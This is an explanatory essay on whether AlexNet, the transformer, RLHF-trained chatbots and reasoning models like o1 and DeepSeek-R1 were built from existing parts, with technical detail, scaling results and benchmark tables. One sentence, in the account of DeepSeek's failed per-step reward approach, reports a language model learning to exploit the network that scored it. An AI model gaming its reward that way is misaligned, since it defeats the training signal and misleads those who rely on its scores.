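Schmidhuber, who describes himself as "obsessed with proper credit assignment", does not accept that the breakthrough began with ImageNet. His team had won eight international contests by the end of 2012. The first three, in 2009, were for connected handwriting, and the team won them with a different kind of neural network from AlexNet. He describes AlexNet as a variant of his laboratory's method and says the Toronto group adopted that method. He also argues that the main ideas were much older, since the winning image networks all combine backpropagation with something like Fukushima's neocognitron and run on a GPU.

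Schmidhuber is right that his Swiss laboratory ran a deep convolutional network on a GPU and won contests with it before AlexNet. His claim that AlexNet "adopted" this approach is harder to accept, because Krizhevsky had written several generations of his own GPU code, and the rectified units and dropout came from Toronto. Some influence is possible, since Krizhevsky started *cuda-convnet* five months after the Swiss report, and AlexNet's split over two GPUs resembles the Swiss group's separate columns.

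How much the Toronto group borrowed from the Lugano group also affects the argument that the breakthrough was inevitable. If the two groups worked independently, each is separate evidence that the combination was within reach. If the Toronto group took its method from Lugano, there was only one discovery, and AlexNet was its best-known application. Schmidhuber's claim to priority therefore makes Krizhevsky's team look more replaceable and his own team less so.

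### How quickly researchers moved

*Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, by Bao, Lu and Li, tracks 5,359 researchers who published at ICML or NeurIPS, the two leading machine learning conferences, in the ten years before 2013. For each year up to 2022, it measures how closely each researcher's new papers resembled their earlier ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was only about 41.

After AlexNet, researchers who stayed closer to their earlier work tended to publish more papers but receive fewer citations. Ten more points of similarity were associated with about 0.28 more papers a year and a citation rank 1.8 percentile points lower among papers at the same conference that year. Researchers who had published the most changed direction the least, as did those in large, long-standing teams. This may have been sensible, since they had the most output to lose. About a fifth of the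 difference in citations reflected the declining popularity of the topics that researchers stayed with.

These are correlations, and the citation result is weaker in some tests. When Bao and colleagues compared 926 matched pairs of researchers, the more persistent ones ranked about one percentile point lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

In 2013 LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and others founded ICLR, a conference for deep learning, and over the following decade the topics at ICML and NeurIPS grew steadily closer to ICLR's. But even after AlexNet's clear win, the citation penalty for researchers who kept to their old subjects was near zero from 2013 to 2015 and built up only afterwards.

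This delay makes it harder to identify the cause from the data. Bao's team found no sign of the penalty before 2013, but that doesn't rule out the speech results and the 2011 contests as causes if such a penalty takes three years to appear, because the effect of a result from 2011 would then have shown up only around 2014. The study also has no comparison group of researchers in a world without AlexNet.

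### The result, its adoption and its makers

Whether AlexNet mattered depends on whether the question is about the technical result, the field's adoption of it, or who achieved it.

Without AlexNet, a similar technical result was likely soon, but probably not in 2012. Several groups had fast GPU software, and ImageNet was public. But nobody else is known to have been close to AlexNet's error rate on ImageNet, and the Swiss group would have needed faster code and a better way to reduce overfitting. If Hinton's group had published the dropout paper in July 2012 but not entered AlexNet, others could have used dropout, and a decisive win in 2013 or 2014 seems likely. If the group hadn't existed, there would have been no dropout paper, and the delay might have been a year or two longer.

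A little arithmetic shows why several contenders make a result likely, and when they do not. Suppose each of n groups has a probability p of succeeding in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For illustration, if four groups each had an independent one-in-four chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. Over two years it rises to 90%. But if all four would fail for the same reason, such as overfitting, the chance in a given year stays close to the 25% of a single group.

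Researchers would probably also have adopted neural networks without AlexNet, though the timing is less certain. Speech recognition was moving to them regardless, with three large companies involved. In computer vision, a narrow win might have persuaded few people, especially if it came from averaging many networks that took months to train. Once some researchers switched, it was easier for others to follow. Dotan and Milli note that Google and Facebook built free software for deep learning and that chip makers designed hardware for it, which gave later researchers another reason to choose neural networks.

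Who won probably mattered less to the technology than to the people and companies involved. Google bought the company that AlexNet's makers founded, and Sutskever later co-founded OpenAI. If Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano had won, the money and attention might have gone there instead. Companies were already hiring its researchers. DeepMind had taken on four of Schmidhuber's former students and postdocs by 2013, and Apple had hired Ueli Meier from the team behind DanNet.

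Near-simultaneous work is good evidence that no single person was indispensable, but it is weaker evidence that a breakthrough was bound to happen, partly because people look for precursors only after something has succeeded. Several groups also converged on learning from unlabelled data, which did not produce the breakthrough, since AlexNet learned from labelled data. Raina's team at Stanford wanted to scale up learning from unlabelled data, and so did a team at Google that used 16,000 processor cores in 2012. Educating Silicon's *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google* describes the Google project. An observer in 2011 who counted the groups working on each idea might well have expected the breakthrough to come from unlabelled data.

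The contenders also depended on the same parts. Many groups could run a neural network on a GPU because Nvidia sold the cards to everyone and provided CUDA for programming them. This makes the combination look likely once the parts existed, but not necessarily the parts themselves. It is much harder to name a group that was about to build a second ImageNet. Without Li's project, vision researchers might have gone on using PASCAL, with fewer than 20,000 images, for years.

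## Was the transformer assembled in the same way?

Eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer in June 2017 as a translation program. Today's language models are based on it. Like AlexNet, the transformer consisted mostly of existing parts, but the parts that distinguished it from earlier networks were at most three years old. Its makers' boldest step was to remove recurrence, the word-by-word processing that most earlier translation networks used.

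### Recurrent networks

Before 2017 the leading translation programs were recurrent networks. A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers that it updates at every step:

hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the current word, also represented as a list of numbers, and hₜ₋₁ is the summary so far. The network uses the same weights at every step, much as a convolutional network uses the same filter at every position.

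Recurrent networks suffer badly from vanishing gradients. Backpropagation has to carry the error back through every step, so a sentence of 30 words acts like a network with 30 layers. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, proposed a unit, the LSTM, that adds to its memory instead of overwriting it. In simplified form,

new memory = old memory + gate × new input

The old memory enters this sum with a fixed weight of 1, so the error signal passes back through it without shrinking or growing. At each step the network computes the gate as a number between 0 and 1, and a value near 0 keeps irrelevant input out of the memory. Another gate controls when the memory affects the rest of the network. On artificial tasks, LSTMs learned to link events more than 1,000 steps apart.

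In 2014 two teams built translation systems from pairs of recurrent networks. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) came first. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (2014), which Sutskever co-wrote two years after AlexNet, followed three months later and used LSTMs. In both systems, an encoder network turns the original sentence into a fixed-length summary, and a decoder network generates the translation from that summary word by word.

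### Attention as an addition to recurrent networks

The summary has the same length whether the sentence has five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this was a bottleneck. They found that an encoder–decoder without attention got much worse as sentences grew longer. It translated the start of one long sentence correctly, but then translated "based on his status as a health care worker" into French as "based on his state of health".

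Their remedy was attention, an operation that weighs every item of the input by its relevance to the item being processed. The encoder keeps a separate list of numbers for each word of the original. Before producing each word of the translation, the program scores every original word against the decoder's current state. It converts the scores into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to take a weighted average of the lists. In translating "European Economic Area" as "zone économique européenne", the network put most of the weight on "Area" first and then moved backwards through the phrase. A small change in a score makes a small change in the average, so backpropagation can train the scoring together with the rest of the network.

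Bahdanau and colleagues trained networks with and without attention on the same English–French data for about five days each. They scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation's words and phrases match those of human translations, on a scale of 0 to 100. Attention raised the score from 17.82 to 26.75. Moses, an established system that used tables of phrases, scored 33.30. On sentences without unknown words, however, an attention network trained for more than twice as long scored 36.15, compared with 35.63 for Moses.

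This network was still a recurrent one, with attention added. It worked through both languages one word at a time, using gated units similar to LSTMs. Bahdanau's team acknowledged that Alex Graves had used a similar method in 2013 to generate handwriting. In Graves's version the focus could only move forwards through the text, whereas translation often needs to change the order of words.

### The formula

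Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, write attention as

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each word has three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. The program computes them by multiplying the list of numbers that represents the word by three grids of learned weights. Q, K and V are tables of all the words' queries, keys and values, and d is the length of a key. Suppose a word with the query (1, 0) attends to two words, which have keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) and values 10 and 20.

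1. Multiply the query by each key, number by number, and add up the products. This gives the scores 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1 and 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0.
2. Divide by √2, since the keys have two numbers each. The scores become 0.71 and 0.
3. Apply the softmax, which raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Since e^0.71 ≈ 2.03 and e^0 = 1, the attention weights are 2.03/3.03 ≈ 0.67 and 1/3.03 ≈ 0.33.
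4. Average the values in these proportions: 0.67 × 10 + 0.33 × 20 ≈ 13.3.

The query matches the first key, so the first value counts twice as much as the second. The program calculates these attention weights anew for every sentence. Unlike the weights of a network, they are not adjusted in training, which changes only the grids of numbers that produce the queries, keys and values.

Dividing by √d matters more when the keys are long. The transformer's keys have 64 numbers, so the scores before division are typically around 8 in size. Scores of 8 and 0 would give attention weights of 0.9997 and 0.0003, where the softmax is so flat that training can barely correct the scores. Dividing by √64 = 8 turns the scores into 1 and 0, which give weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

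### The parts and their dates

| Part | First published | Original use | Age in June 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder–decoder layout | June 2014 | Translation | 3 years |
| Attention in a translation network | September 2014 | Translation | 2 years 9 months |
| Adam | December 2014 | Training of many kinds | 2 years 6 months |
| Residual connections | December 2015 | Image recognition | 1 year 6 months |
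| Layer normalisation | July 2016 | Training networks, including recurrent ones | 11 months |

Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) is a rule for correcting the weights. It keeps running averages of each weight's recent slopes and of their squares, and uses them to adapt the size of each correction.

Residual connections come from He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, who used them to train image networks of up to 152 layers for the ImageNet contest. The output of a layer, or of a small group of layers, becomes

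y = x + F(x)

where x is the input and F(x) is what the layers compute from it. Because x passes through unchanged, the error signal has a path backwards that doesn't shrink it. The LSTM's memory uses the same kind of addition from one word to the next.

Layer normalisation rescales the numbers in a layer using their own average and spread. Ba, Kiros and Hinton developed it in *Layer Normalization* (2016), partly because batch normalisation, which averages over many examples, was hard to apply to recurrent networks. They found it very effective at keeping recurrent networks stable. The transformer, which was promoted mainly for having no recurrence, adopted layer normalisation a year later.

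The transformer also uses two of AlexNet's features. Every layer includes a small fully connected network that applies the function max(0, x), and Vaswani's team trained the model with dropout. Their base model had 65 million weights, about as many as AlexNet.

### Taking out the recurrence

Attention, previously an extra, is central to the transformer. The model relates the words of a sentence directly to one another, which is called self-attention, and passes no running summary from word to word. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the eight, illustrates this in Google's announcement, *Transformer* (Uszkoreit, 2017), with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network has to process every word between "bank" and "river" before it can determine which kind of bank is meant. Self-attention connects the two words in one step, however far apart they are.

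The encoder and decoder each have six layers. In each layer, self-attention mixes information between the words, and then the small fully connected network processes every word separately. The decoder layers also have an attention step that connects them to the original sentence, as in Bahdanau's design.

A transformer layer can process all the words at the same time, which suits GPUs. A recurrent network leaves much of a GPU idle because each step can't start until the previous one finishes. Self-attention also needs less arithmetic for short texts. Leaving out constant factors, a recurrent layer needs n × d² operations for n words with d numbers each, and self-attention needs n² × d. For a sentence of 30 words and the base model's 512 numbers per word, that is about 7.9 million operations for the recurrent layer and 460,000 for self-attention. For texts longer than 512 words, self-attention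 needs more operations.

Vaswani and colleagues also chose a form of attention that suited the hardware. Bahdanau's team had computed the attention scores with a small neural network. Vaswani's team instead multiplied queries by keys, which takes a similar amount of computation in theory but is much faster in practice, because highly optimised code already existed for multiplying two large grids of numbers.

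During training, even the decoder can handle all its positions at once, since the program already has the correct translation. The program sets the scores of later words to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into attention weights of zero, so that no position can draw on the words after it. When the trained network translates a new sentence, it produces one word at a time.

Dropping the recurrence removed information about word order, because a weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The network would have processed "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" identically. Vaswani's team therefore added a position signal, made of sine and cosine waves of different lengths, to each word's list of numbers.

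The transformer also splits attention into eight heads that run in parallel. A single head produces one average per word, which can mix different kinds of relation. With several heads, one head can link a verb to its object while another links "its" to the noun it refers to. Each head works with 64 numbers per word instead of 512, so the total computation is about the same as for one full-size head.

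### Results on translation

The team trained on a public collection of 4.5 million English–German sentence pairs and another of 36 million English–French pairs, using one machine with eight Nvidia P100 cards. They estimated that the cards could together sustain about 76 trillion operations a second. The base model took 12 hours to train, and a bigger one with 213 million weights took three and a half days.

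| Model | English–German BLEU | Training operations |
|---|---|---|
| Google's earlier recurrent system | 24.6 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |
| Convolutional network | 25.16 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Average of several convolutional networks | 26.36 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base model is the more impressive of the two because it beat every earlier system with a third of the computing used by the least compute-intensive rival in the table, while the big model used as much as Google's recurrent system. For French, the abstract gives a score of 41.8 and the body of the paper gives 41.0. Both are higher than the best earlier single network's 40.56, but only 41.8 is higher than the 41.29 for the best average of several networks. With little adjustment, the design also did well at parsing, the task of working out a sentence's grammatical structure.

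The transformer's lead over earlier work was much smaller than AlexNet's, at about two points out of 100 on translation into German. In the team's own trials on the base model, individual parts had even smaller effects.

| Change to the base model | BLEU | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | |
| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 | −2.1 |
| No dropout | 24.6 | −1.2 |
| One head instead of eight | 24.9 | −0.9 |
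| 32 heads | 25.4 | −0.4 |
| Position signals learned in training instead of waves | 25.7 | −0.1 |

Removing dropout, which was five years old, hurt performance more than using a single attention head. Vaswani and colleagues report no version without residual connections or layer normalisation, and none with recurrence restored, though these comparisons would be the most informative.

### Which parts pass the test?

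Adam, residual connections and layer normalisation clearly count as old components, because all three were already in use and the transformer's makers left them essentially unchanged. Attention also counts, since multiplying queries by keys was already common and the team added only the division by √d. The encoder–decoder counts if the component is defined as the layout, with one half for each language, but not if it is defined as a pair of recurrent networks.

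Position signals also predate the transformer. *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) appeared a month earlier and describes the convolutional system in the table above. That system already added a learned list of numbers for each position. The transformer's waves were a new formula for the same purpose and made no real difference to the score.

It is less clear whether the heads were new. In March 2017, *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* described a network that computed several sets of attention weights for one sentence, so that each set could focus on a different part. But every set was used to average the same lists of numbers, one for each word, which came from an LSTM. Each of the transformer's heads has its own queries, keys and values, so by the test the heads are probably new. They improved the score by 0.9 points.

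One could also argue that attention is far older than 2014. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, proved that a simplified form of self-attention is equivalent to a kind of network from the early 1990s, in which one network sets the weights of another while it runs. The simplification is to leave out the softmax. In the worked example, the output would then be the plain sum of score times value, without the scaling:

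1 × 10 + 0 × 20 = 10

The program could get the same answer by first combining the keys and values into one small set of weights, 10 × (1, 0) + 20 × (0, 1) = (10, 20), and then multiplying it by the query (1, 0). The older network would have written those same weights. This links the two methods mathematically, but it doesn't make the transformer's attention a component from the 1990s. Without the softmax, the attention weights need not add up to 1, so the output is no longer an average. As with Linnainmaa and backpropagation, the existence of an earlier equivalent doesn't show that later researchers borrowed it. Vaswani and colleagues cite Bahdanau's paper for attention and none of the early work on such networks.

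The remaining change, removing recurrence, didn't add a component, and others had already tried it. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) used attention without recurrence to judge whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Its network matched or beat the best previous results with almost ten times fewer weights, and the basic version ignored word order. Uszkoreit, one of the paper's four authors, proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention in translation a year later. The convolutional systems had also dropped recurrence, but in those the number of steps between two words still grows with their distance.

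The narrow claim that no new component was responsible for the gain therefore fits the transformer at least as well as it fits AlexNet, which depended on dropout. The wider claim, that there was no new idea, is harder to defend, because someone had to believe that attention could work without recurrence. Everyone in the field knew about attention by 2015, but they used it almost entirely to supplement recurrent networks.

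The transformer also differed from AlexNet in the ages and origins of its parts. Layer normalisation, the last of the five parts in the table to appear, came 11 months before the transformer, whereas ImageNet came three years before AlexNet. Most of the transformer's parts were also developed by neural network researchers for use in neural networks. Its makers clearly borrowed residual connections from image recognition, but attention and the encoder–decoder came from translation, the task they built the transformer for.

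### Measuring the combination

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested how much the transformer and its later refinements improved on the LSTM. They wanted to explain an estimate from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods had made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is 2 if a new method reaches the same result with half the operations.

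All their networks learned to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in text from the web. The loss measures error as the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A loss of 5.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about one in 200.

The first experiments were ablations on a very small transformer with 3.6 million weights. The team replaced one component at a time with an alternative, tried several step sizes for each version, and measured how much computing it took to reach a loss of 5.3.

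| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before attention | Normalising after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a variant of Adam | Gradient descent with momentum | 1.67 |
| Rotary position signals | Sine and cosine waves | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a newer formula for the units | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Simplified normalisation (RMSNorm) | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer schedule for the step size | Older schedule | under 1.05 |

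The team then built a "retro" transformer that reversed, all at once, several refinements made after 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was 1.33 times as efficient. The modern transformer should also have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but it was 7.9 times as efficient.

Gundlach and colleagues explain this with a car analogy. A modern car with a Model T engine may run worse than a Model T did, because the old engine doesn't fit the rest of the car. Anyone who measured the value of modern engines this way would overrate them. Similarly, Adam helps transformers, while most of the best LSTMs used other training rules.

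The shortfall comes almost entirely from the refinements made after 2017. The prediction is 2.7 times too high both for those refinements alone and for the whole step from the LSTM. The experiment doesn't show whether the parts that Vaswani's team joined in 2017 gave a larger or smaller gain together than separately, because it treats the move from the LSTM to the retro transformer as one step. The size of the shortfall is also uncertain. The figures of 1.33 and 7.9 come from curves fitted to many training runs. When Gundlach's team calculated the gains from individual runs, the refinements together gave a 2.7-fold gain, not far below the predicted 3.55, and the whole step from the LSTM gave 5.9.

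### An advantage that grows with computing

The other main experiment changed the size of the networks. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, all on the same kind of text, with 40 training tokens per weight. For each design they tried eight step sizes at each of 11 network sizes and fitted a rule for choosing the best one. They then fitted the curve

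L − 1.9 = A / C^α

where L is the loss, C is the number of training operations, and A and α are constants for each design. The 1.9 is their estimate of the loss that no network can avoid, because text is never fully predictable.

The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the retro one and 0.067 for the LSTM. With ten times the computing, the avoidable part of the loss falls by about 19% for the modern transformer but only 14% for the LSTM. To match the modern transformer, the LSTM needs 7.9 times as much computing at the high-loss end of the measured range and 29 times as much at a lower loss. If the curves are extended to the amounts of computing in use in 2017, the gap is about 77 times. By these exponents, the gap nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computing.

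The refinements since 2017, by contrast, gave a gain that hardly depended on scale, because the modern and retro transformers had almost the same exponent. The gap between AdamW and gradient descent hardly depended on scale either. The curves, extended to 2023 and combined with some estimates from other studies, give a total gain of 3,360 times since 2012. This is the product of a factor of 352 from the move from the LSTM to an early transformer, 3.7 from a better rule for dividing computing between larger networks and more text, and 2.6 from everything else.

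The value of a part thus depends on the parts around it, and the value of a whole design can depend on its size. In Mishkin's trials on the copy of AlexNet, the gains from separate changes nearly added up, but those trials were all at about one scale. Someone who compared the transformer with an LSTM only on tiny networks would have seen a useful gain and had little reason to expect a gain ten times larger in bigger networks.

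### How firm are the numbers?

The figure of 77 is an extrapolation. The largest transformer in these experiments took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations to train, by the usual count of six operations per weight per token. That is roughly a hundredth of what the big translation model took in 2017. The budget assumed for 2023 is about 60,000 times larger than that of any model the team trained. Changing the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction would give 2023 totals ranging from 485 to 35,860, even with the curves held fixed at a point inside the measured range.

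The figures also differ between versions of the study. The abstract on the website of the ICML conference, where Gundlach and colleagues presented the work in 2026, gives a total of 6,930 instead of 3,360. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 essay from the research organisation Forethought, quotes 91 instead of 77 for the gap in 2017. Other estimates vary even more. *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared published models and put the transformer's gain at 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7, but Gundlach's team quotes 60 from the same work. The direction of the result looks more reliable than its size, since an earlier study of speech models, which Gundlach's team cites, also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs.

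The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage. Researchers have spent years working out how to scale up transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published on scaling up LSTMs. They did check that one layer worked better than two. But they used an older training method that carries the LSTM's corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer could use all 128 tokens of each training passage. Better settings might narrow the gap.

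The study's LSTM also had no attention. By 2017 the rival in translation was a recurrent network with attention, so if the same pattern holds in translation, the 77-fold gap overstates what removing recurrence alone achieved. But the gap is measured in operations, and an LSTM that needed 77 times the operations would take more than 77 times as long on a GPU, because so many of its steps have to run in sequence.

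Forethought also points out that loss on ordinary text is only a proxy for how well a model performs useful tasks. It adds that Gundlach's team assumed a constant gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token, while other studies have found larger gains that grow with the amount of computing. If those studies are right, the transformer was not the only design since 2012 whose advantage depended on scale.

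## Do chatbots and reasoning models fit the pattern?

Chatbots and reasoning models both started from transformers that had already learned to predict web text. Chatbots add learning from human ratings, a method researchers first tried on games and simulated robots. Reasoning models, which write out long solutions before they answer, add practice on problems whose answers a program can check. Both consist mostly of existing parts, but practice on such problems worked well only once language models were good enough to benefit from it.

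### Learning from human ratings

Both advances use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a score called a reward, and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In a video game the reward can be the points. For many other tasks nobody can write down a suitable formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define. People couldn't score everything the robot did, because training can take thousands of hours of experience. The team therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict people's preferences. Three processes run side by side:

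1. The first network acts, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicts.
2. The program picks pairs of short clips of this behaviour, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair.
3. Training adjusts the reward model to fit all the choices so far.

The third process uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for two clips, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is

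P = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

This is the softmax again, applied to two scores. For R₁ = 2 and R₂ = 1, it gives a 73% probability that the person picks the first clip. If the person picks the second clip instead, training lowers R₁ and raises R₂.

Each comparison took a person three to five seconds, and the backflip took about an hour of comparisons. The method was itself a combination. Christiano and colleagues followed the basic approach that Akrour and others had published by 2012 for much simpler tasks, and they describe their main contribution as scaling it up to deep networks.

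### From robots to chatbots

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, is a transformer with 175 billion weights that learned to predict the next token of text, mostly from the web. This first, general stage of training is called pretraining. GPT-3 wrote fluently but did not reliably do what users asked, since continuing a web page and following an instruction are different tasks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to help fix this. The contractors first wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the language model's own answers to other prompts, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

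The contractors preferred the resulting program, InstructGPT, to GPT-3, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion weights and GPT-3 had 175 billion. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of the task. Some of this gain came from imitating the model answers, but InstructGPT also won about 73% of comparisons with a version that had learned only by imitation, so the ratings also helped.

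These figures measure people's preferences, not the model's ability. InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard language tests until Ouyang and colleagues mixed ordinary text prediction back into the training. But on tasks such as summarising a given text, it made up information about half as often as GPT-3. OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

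The age claim holds for chatbots, since the method of training on human ratings was almost five years old and GPT-3 almost two when Ouyang's team combined them. The joining claim also holds, although others had already made a similar combination. In 2019 and 2020, researchers used human ratings to teach language models to summarise text, and Ouyang's team call their work a direct application of the method to a wider range of tasks. The origin claim is only half true, because Christiano's team tested the method on robots and games but wanted a general way to give AI systems goals that nobody can write down.

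### Learning from checked answers

For some problems, a program can replace the human rater by comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running code on test cases. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to work through problems at length. OpenAI compared it with GPT-4o, a general model from the same year. On a scale of programming skill like the one used for chess, o1 scored 1,673 and GPT-4o scored 808. On difficult science questions, o1 answered 77.3% correctly and GPT-4o answered 50.6% correctly. OpenAI published few details of the method.

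The Chinese company DeepSeek gave a much fuller account four months later, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion weights, and first trained a version called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. The final model, R1, also learned from examples and human preferences, mainly to make its answers more readable and the model more useful for other tasks. The table shows the share of problems each model solved in one attempt on the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians.

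| Model | Reinforcement learning on checked answers | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 9.3% |
| o1 | Yes | 74.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | No | 15.6% |
| R1-Zero | Yes, and nothing else | 77.9% |
| R1 | Yes, with other training | 79.8% |

The step from V3-Base to R1-Zero is the cleanest comparison, because only the reinforcement learning changed. (These scores are now history. OpenAI has retired the preview version of o1 and is phasing out o1 itself.)

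For each question, DeepSeek's program generated 16 answers and gave each one a reward r. Leaving out a second reward for correct layout, r was 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The program then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

A = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of the 16 answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. R1-Zero went through 10,400 rounds of 32 questions, with 16 answers per question, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its solutions grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches without being shown how.

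This training rule, GRPO, is the newest method among the components. DeepSeek researchers published it in February 2024 as a simpler form of PPO, the 2017 rule that InstructGPT used. AlexNet also used a recent component from its own team, dropout, but GRPO probably mattered less than dropout did. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, got large gains on a number puzzle with PPO, and in their experience the choice of rule made little difference. The claim that no new component was responsible for the gain therefore looks safer here than for AlexNet. The origin claim also fits well, since programmers built compilers, and teachers set competition problems, long before anyone used them to train language models.

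The idea of the combination was also common. Sequoia Capital's *Teaching LLMs to Reason Better by Thinking Longer*, an interview with members of the o1 team, describes joining language models to the kind of learning behind AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as a long-standing goal of many leading labs. DeepSeek's team tried two other ways of doing it, and both failed. The first was AlphaGo's search method, which explores possible continuations step by step. Text offers vastly more continuations than a board game, and the team couldn't train a network to judge half-finished solutions well enough. The second was to reward each step of a solution instead of the final answer. Steps were hard to define and to check automatically, and the language model learned to exploit the network that did the scoring. Both methods had worked elsewhere, so knowing that the parts work is little help in predicting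 which combinations will succeed.

### Why weaker models did not learn

DeepSeek's first attempts at the combination that eventually worked also failed. The team began with models of 7 billion and 16 billion weights, which wrote longer and longer answers but repeated themselves and never improved meaningfully on the AIME. Models with 32, 230 and 671 billion weights did improve.

The formula for A suggests a reason. If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the question. As with the competing research groups, if each answer independently has a probability p of being right, the chance of at least one success is

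1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

At V3-Base's starting AIME score of 15.6%, this comes to 93%. At 1% it is 15%, and at 0.1% it is less than 2%. A weak model therefore wastes nearly all of its practice. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) likewise argues that reinforcement learning began to work on language models because they had become good enough to earn some reward from the start.

But the number of weights is a poor measure of "good enough". *DeepSeek-R1* also reports that a 7-billion-weight model specialised in mathematics solved 22.3% of the AIME problems after reinforcement learning, while the ordinary instruction-following version solved 7.9%. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce the result, lists another 7-billion-weight model, MiMo, at 56.4%, compared with the 47.0% DeepSeek reached by the same kind of training with 32 billion weights.

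Gandhi's team looked for the missing quality in two models of equal size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 by computing (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with similarly low scores, but after training Qwen reached about 60% and Llama about 30%. Before training, Qwen checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama.

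The team then trained Llama on examples of these habits before the reinforcement learning began, and it caught up with Qwen. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked just as well. Filler text of the same length did not help, so Llama did not merely need to write more. This evidence is strong, but it covers only one game and two small models. Model size is a misleading guide here, since even a Llama model with 70 billion weights rarely backtracked.

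The threshold isn't sharp, and it depends on the task. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) tried reinforcement learning at many points in the pretraining of a 1-billion-weight model. After only 4 billion of 50 billion tokens, reinforcement learning raised the score on grade-school maths problems from about 2% to 18% in the best of four runs, but others at this stage brought no improvement. The gains became reliable after about 10 billion tokens. On harder competition problems, reinforcement learning helped at every stage but never matched training on worked solutions. *How reinforcement learning after next-token prediction facilitates learning* gives a theoretical result consistent with these experiments. It proves that, for a simplified model and task, reinforcement learning after pretraining succeeds efficiently if long, worked-out examples are not too rare in the pretraining data.

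However, V3-Base may have picked up such habits from other AI systems. Its web text included many answers written by OpenAI's models, although DeepSeek says it did not add them on purpose. To rule out copying from o1, the team chose a 7-billion-weight maths model released before o1, and that model still improved.

A component can therefore exist for years before it is good enough for a particular combination. Researchers had trained language models on their own correct solutions by 2022, but according to Gandhi and colleagues, the older methods stopped improving after a few rounds. Similarly, GPUs sped up neural networks only modestly in 2006 but greatly by 2009. For reasoning models, the limiting component was a strong enough language model. Depending on the starting point, the lag was more than four years (GPT-3 to o1) or about a month (DeepSeek-V3-Base to R1).

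### Only new data?

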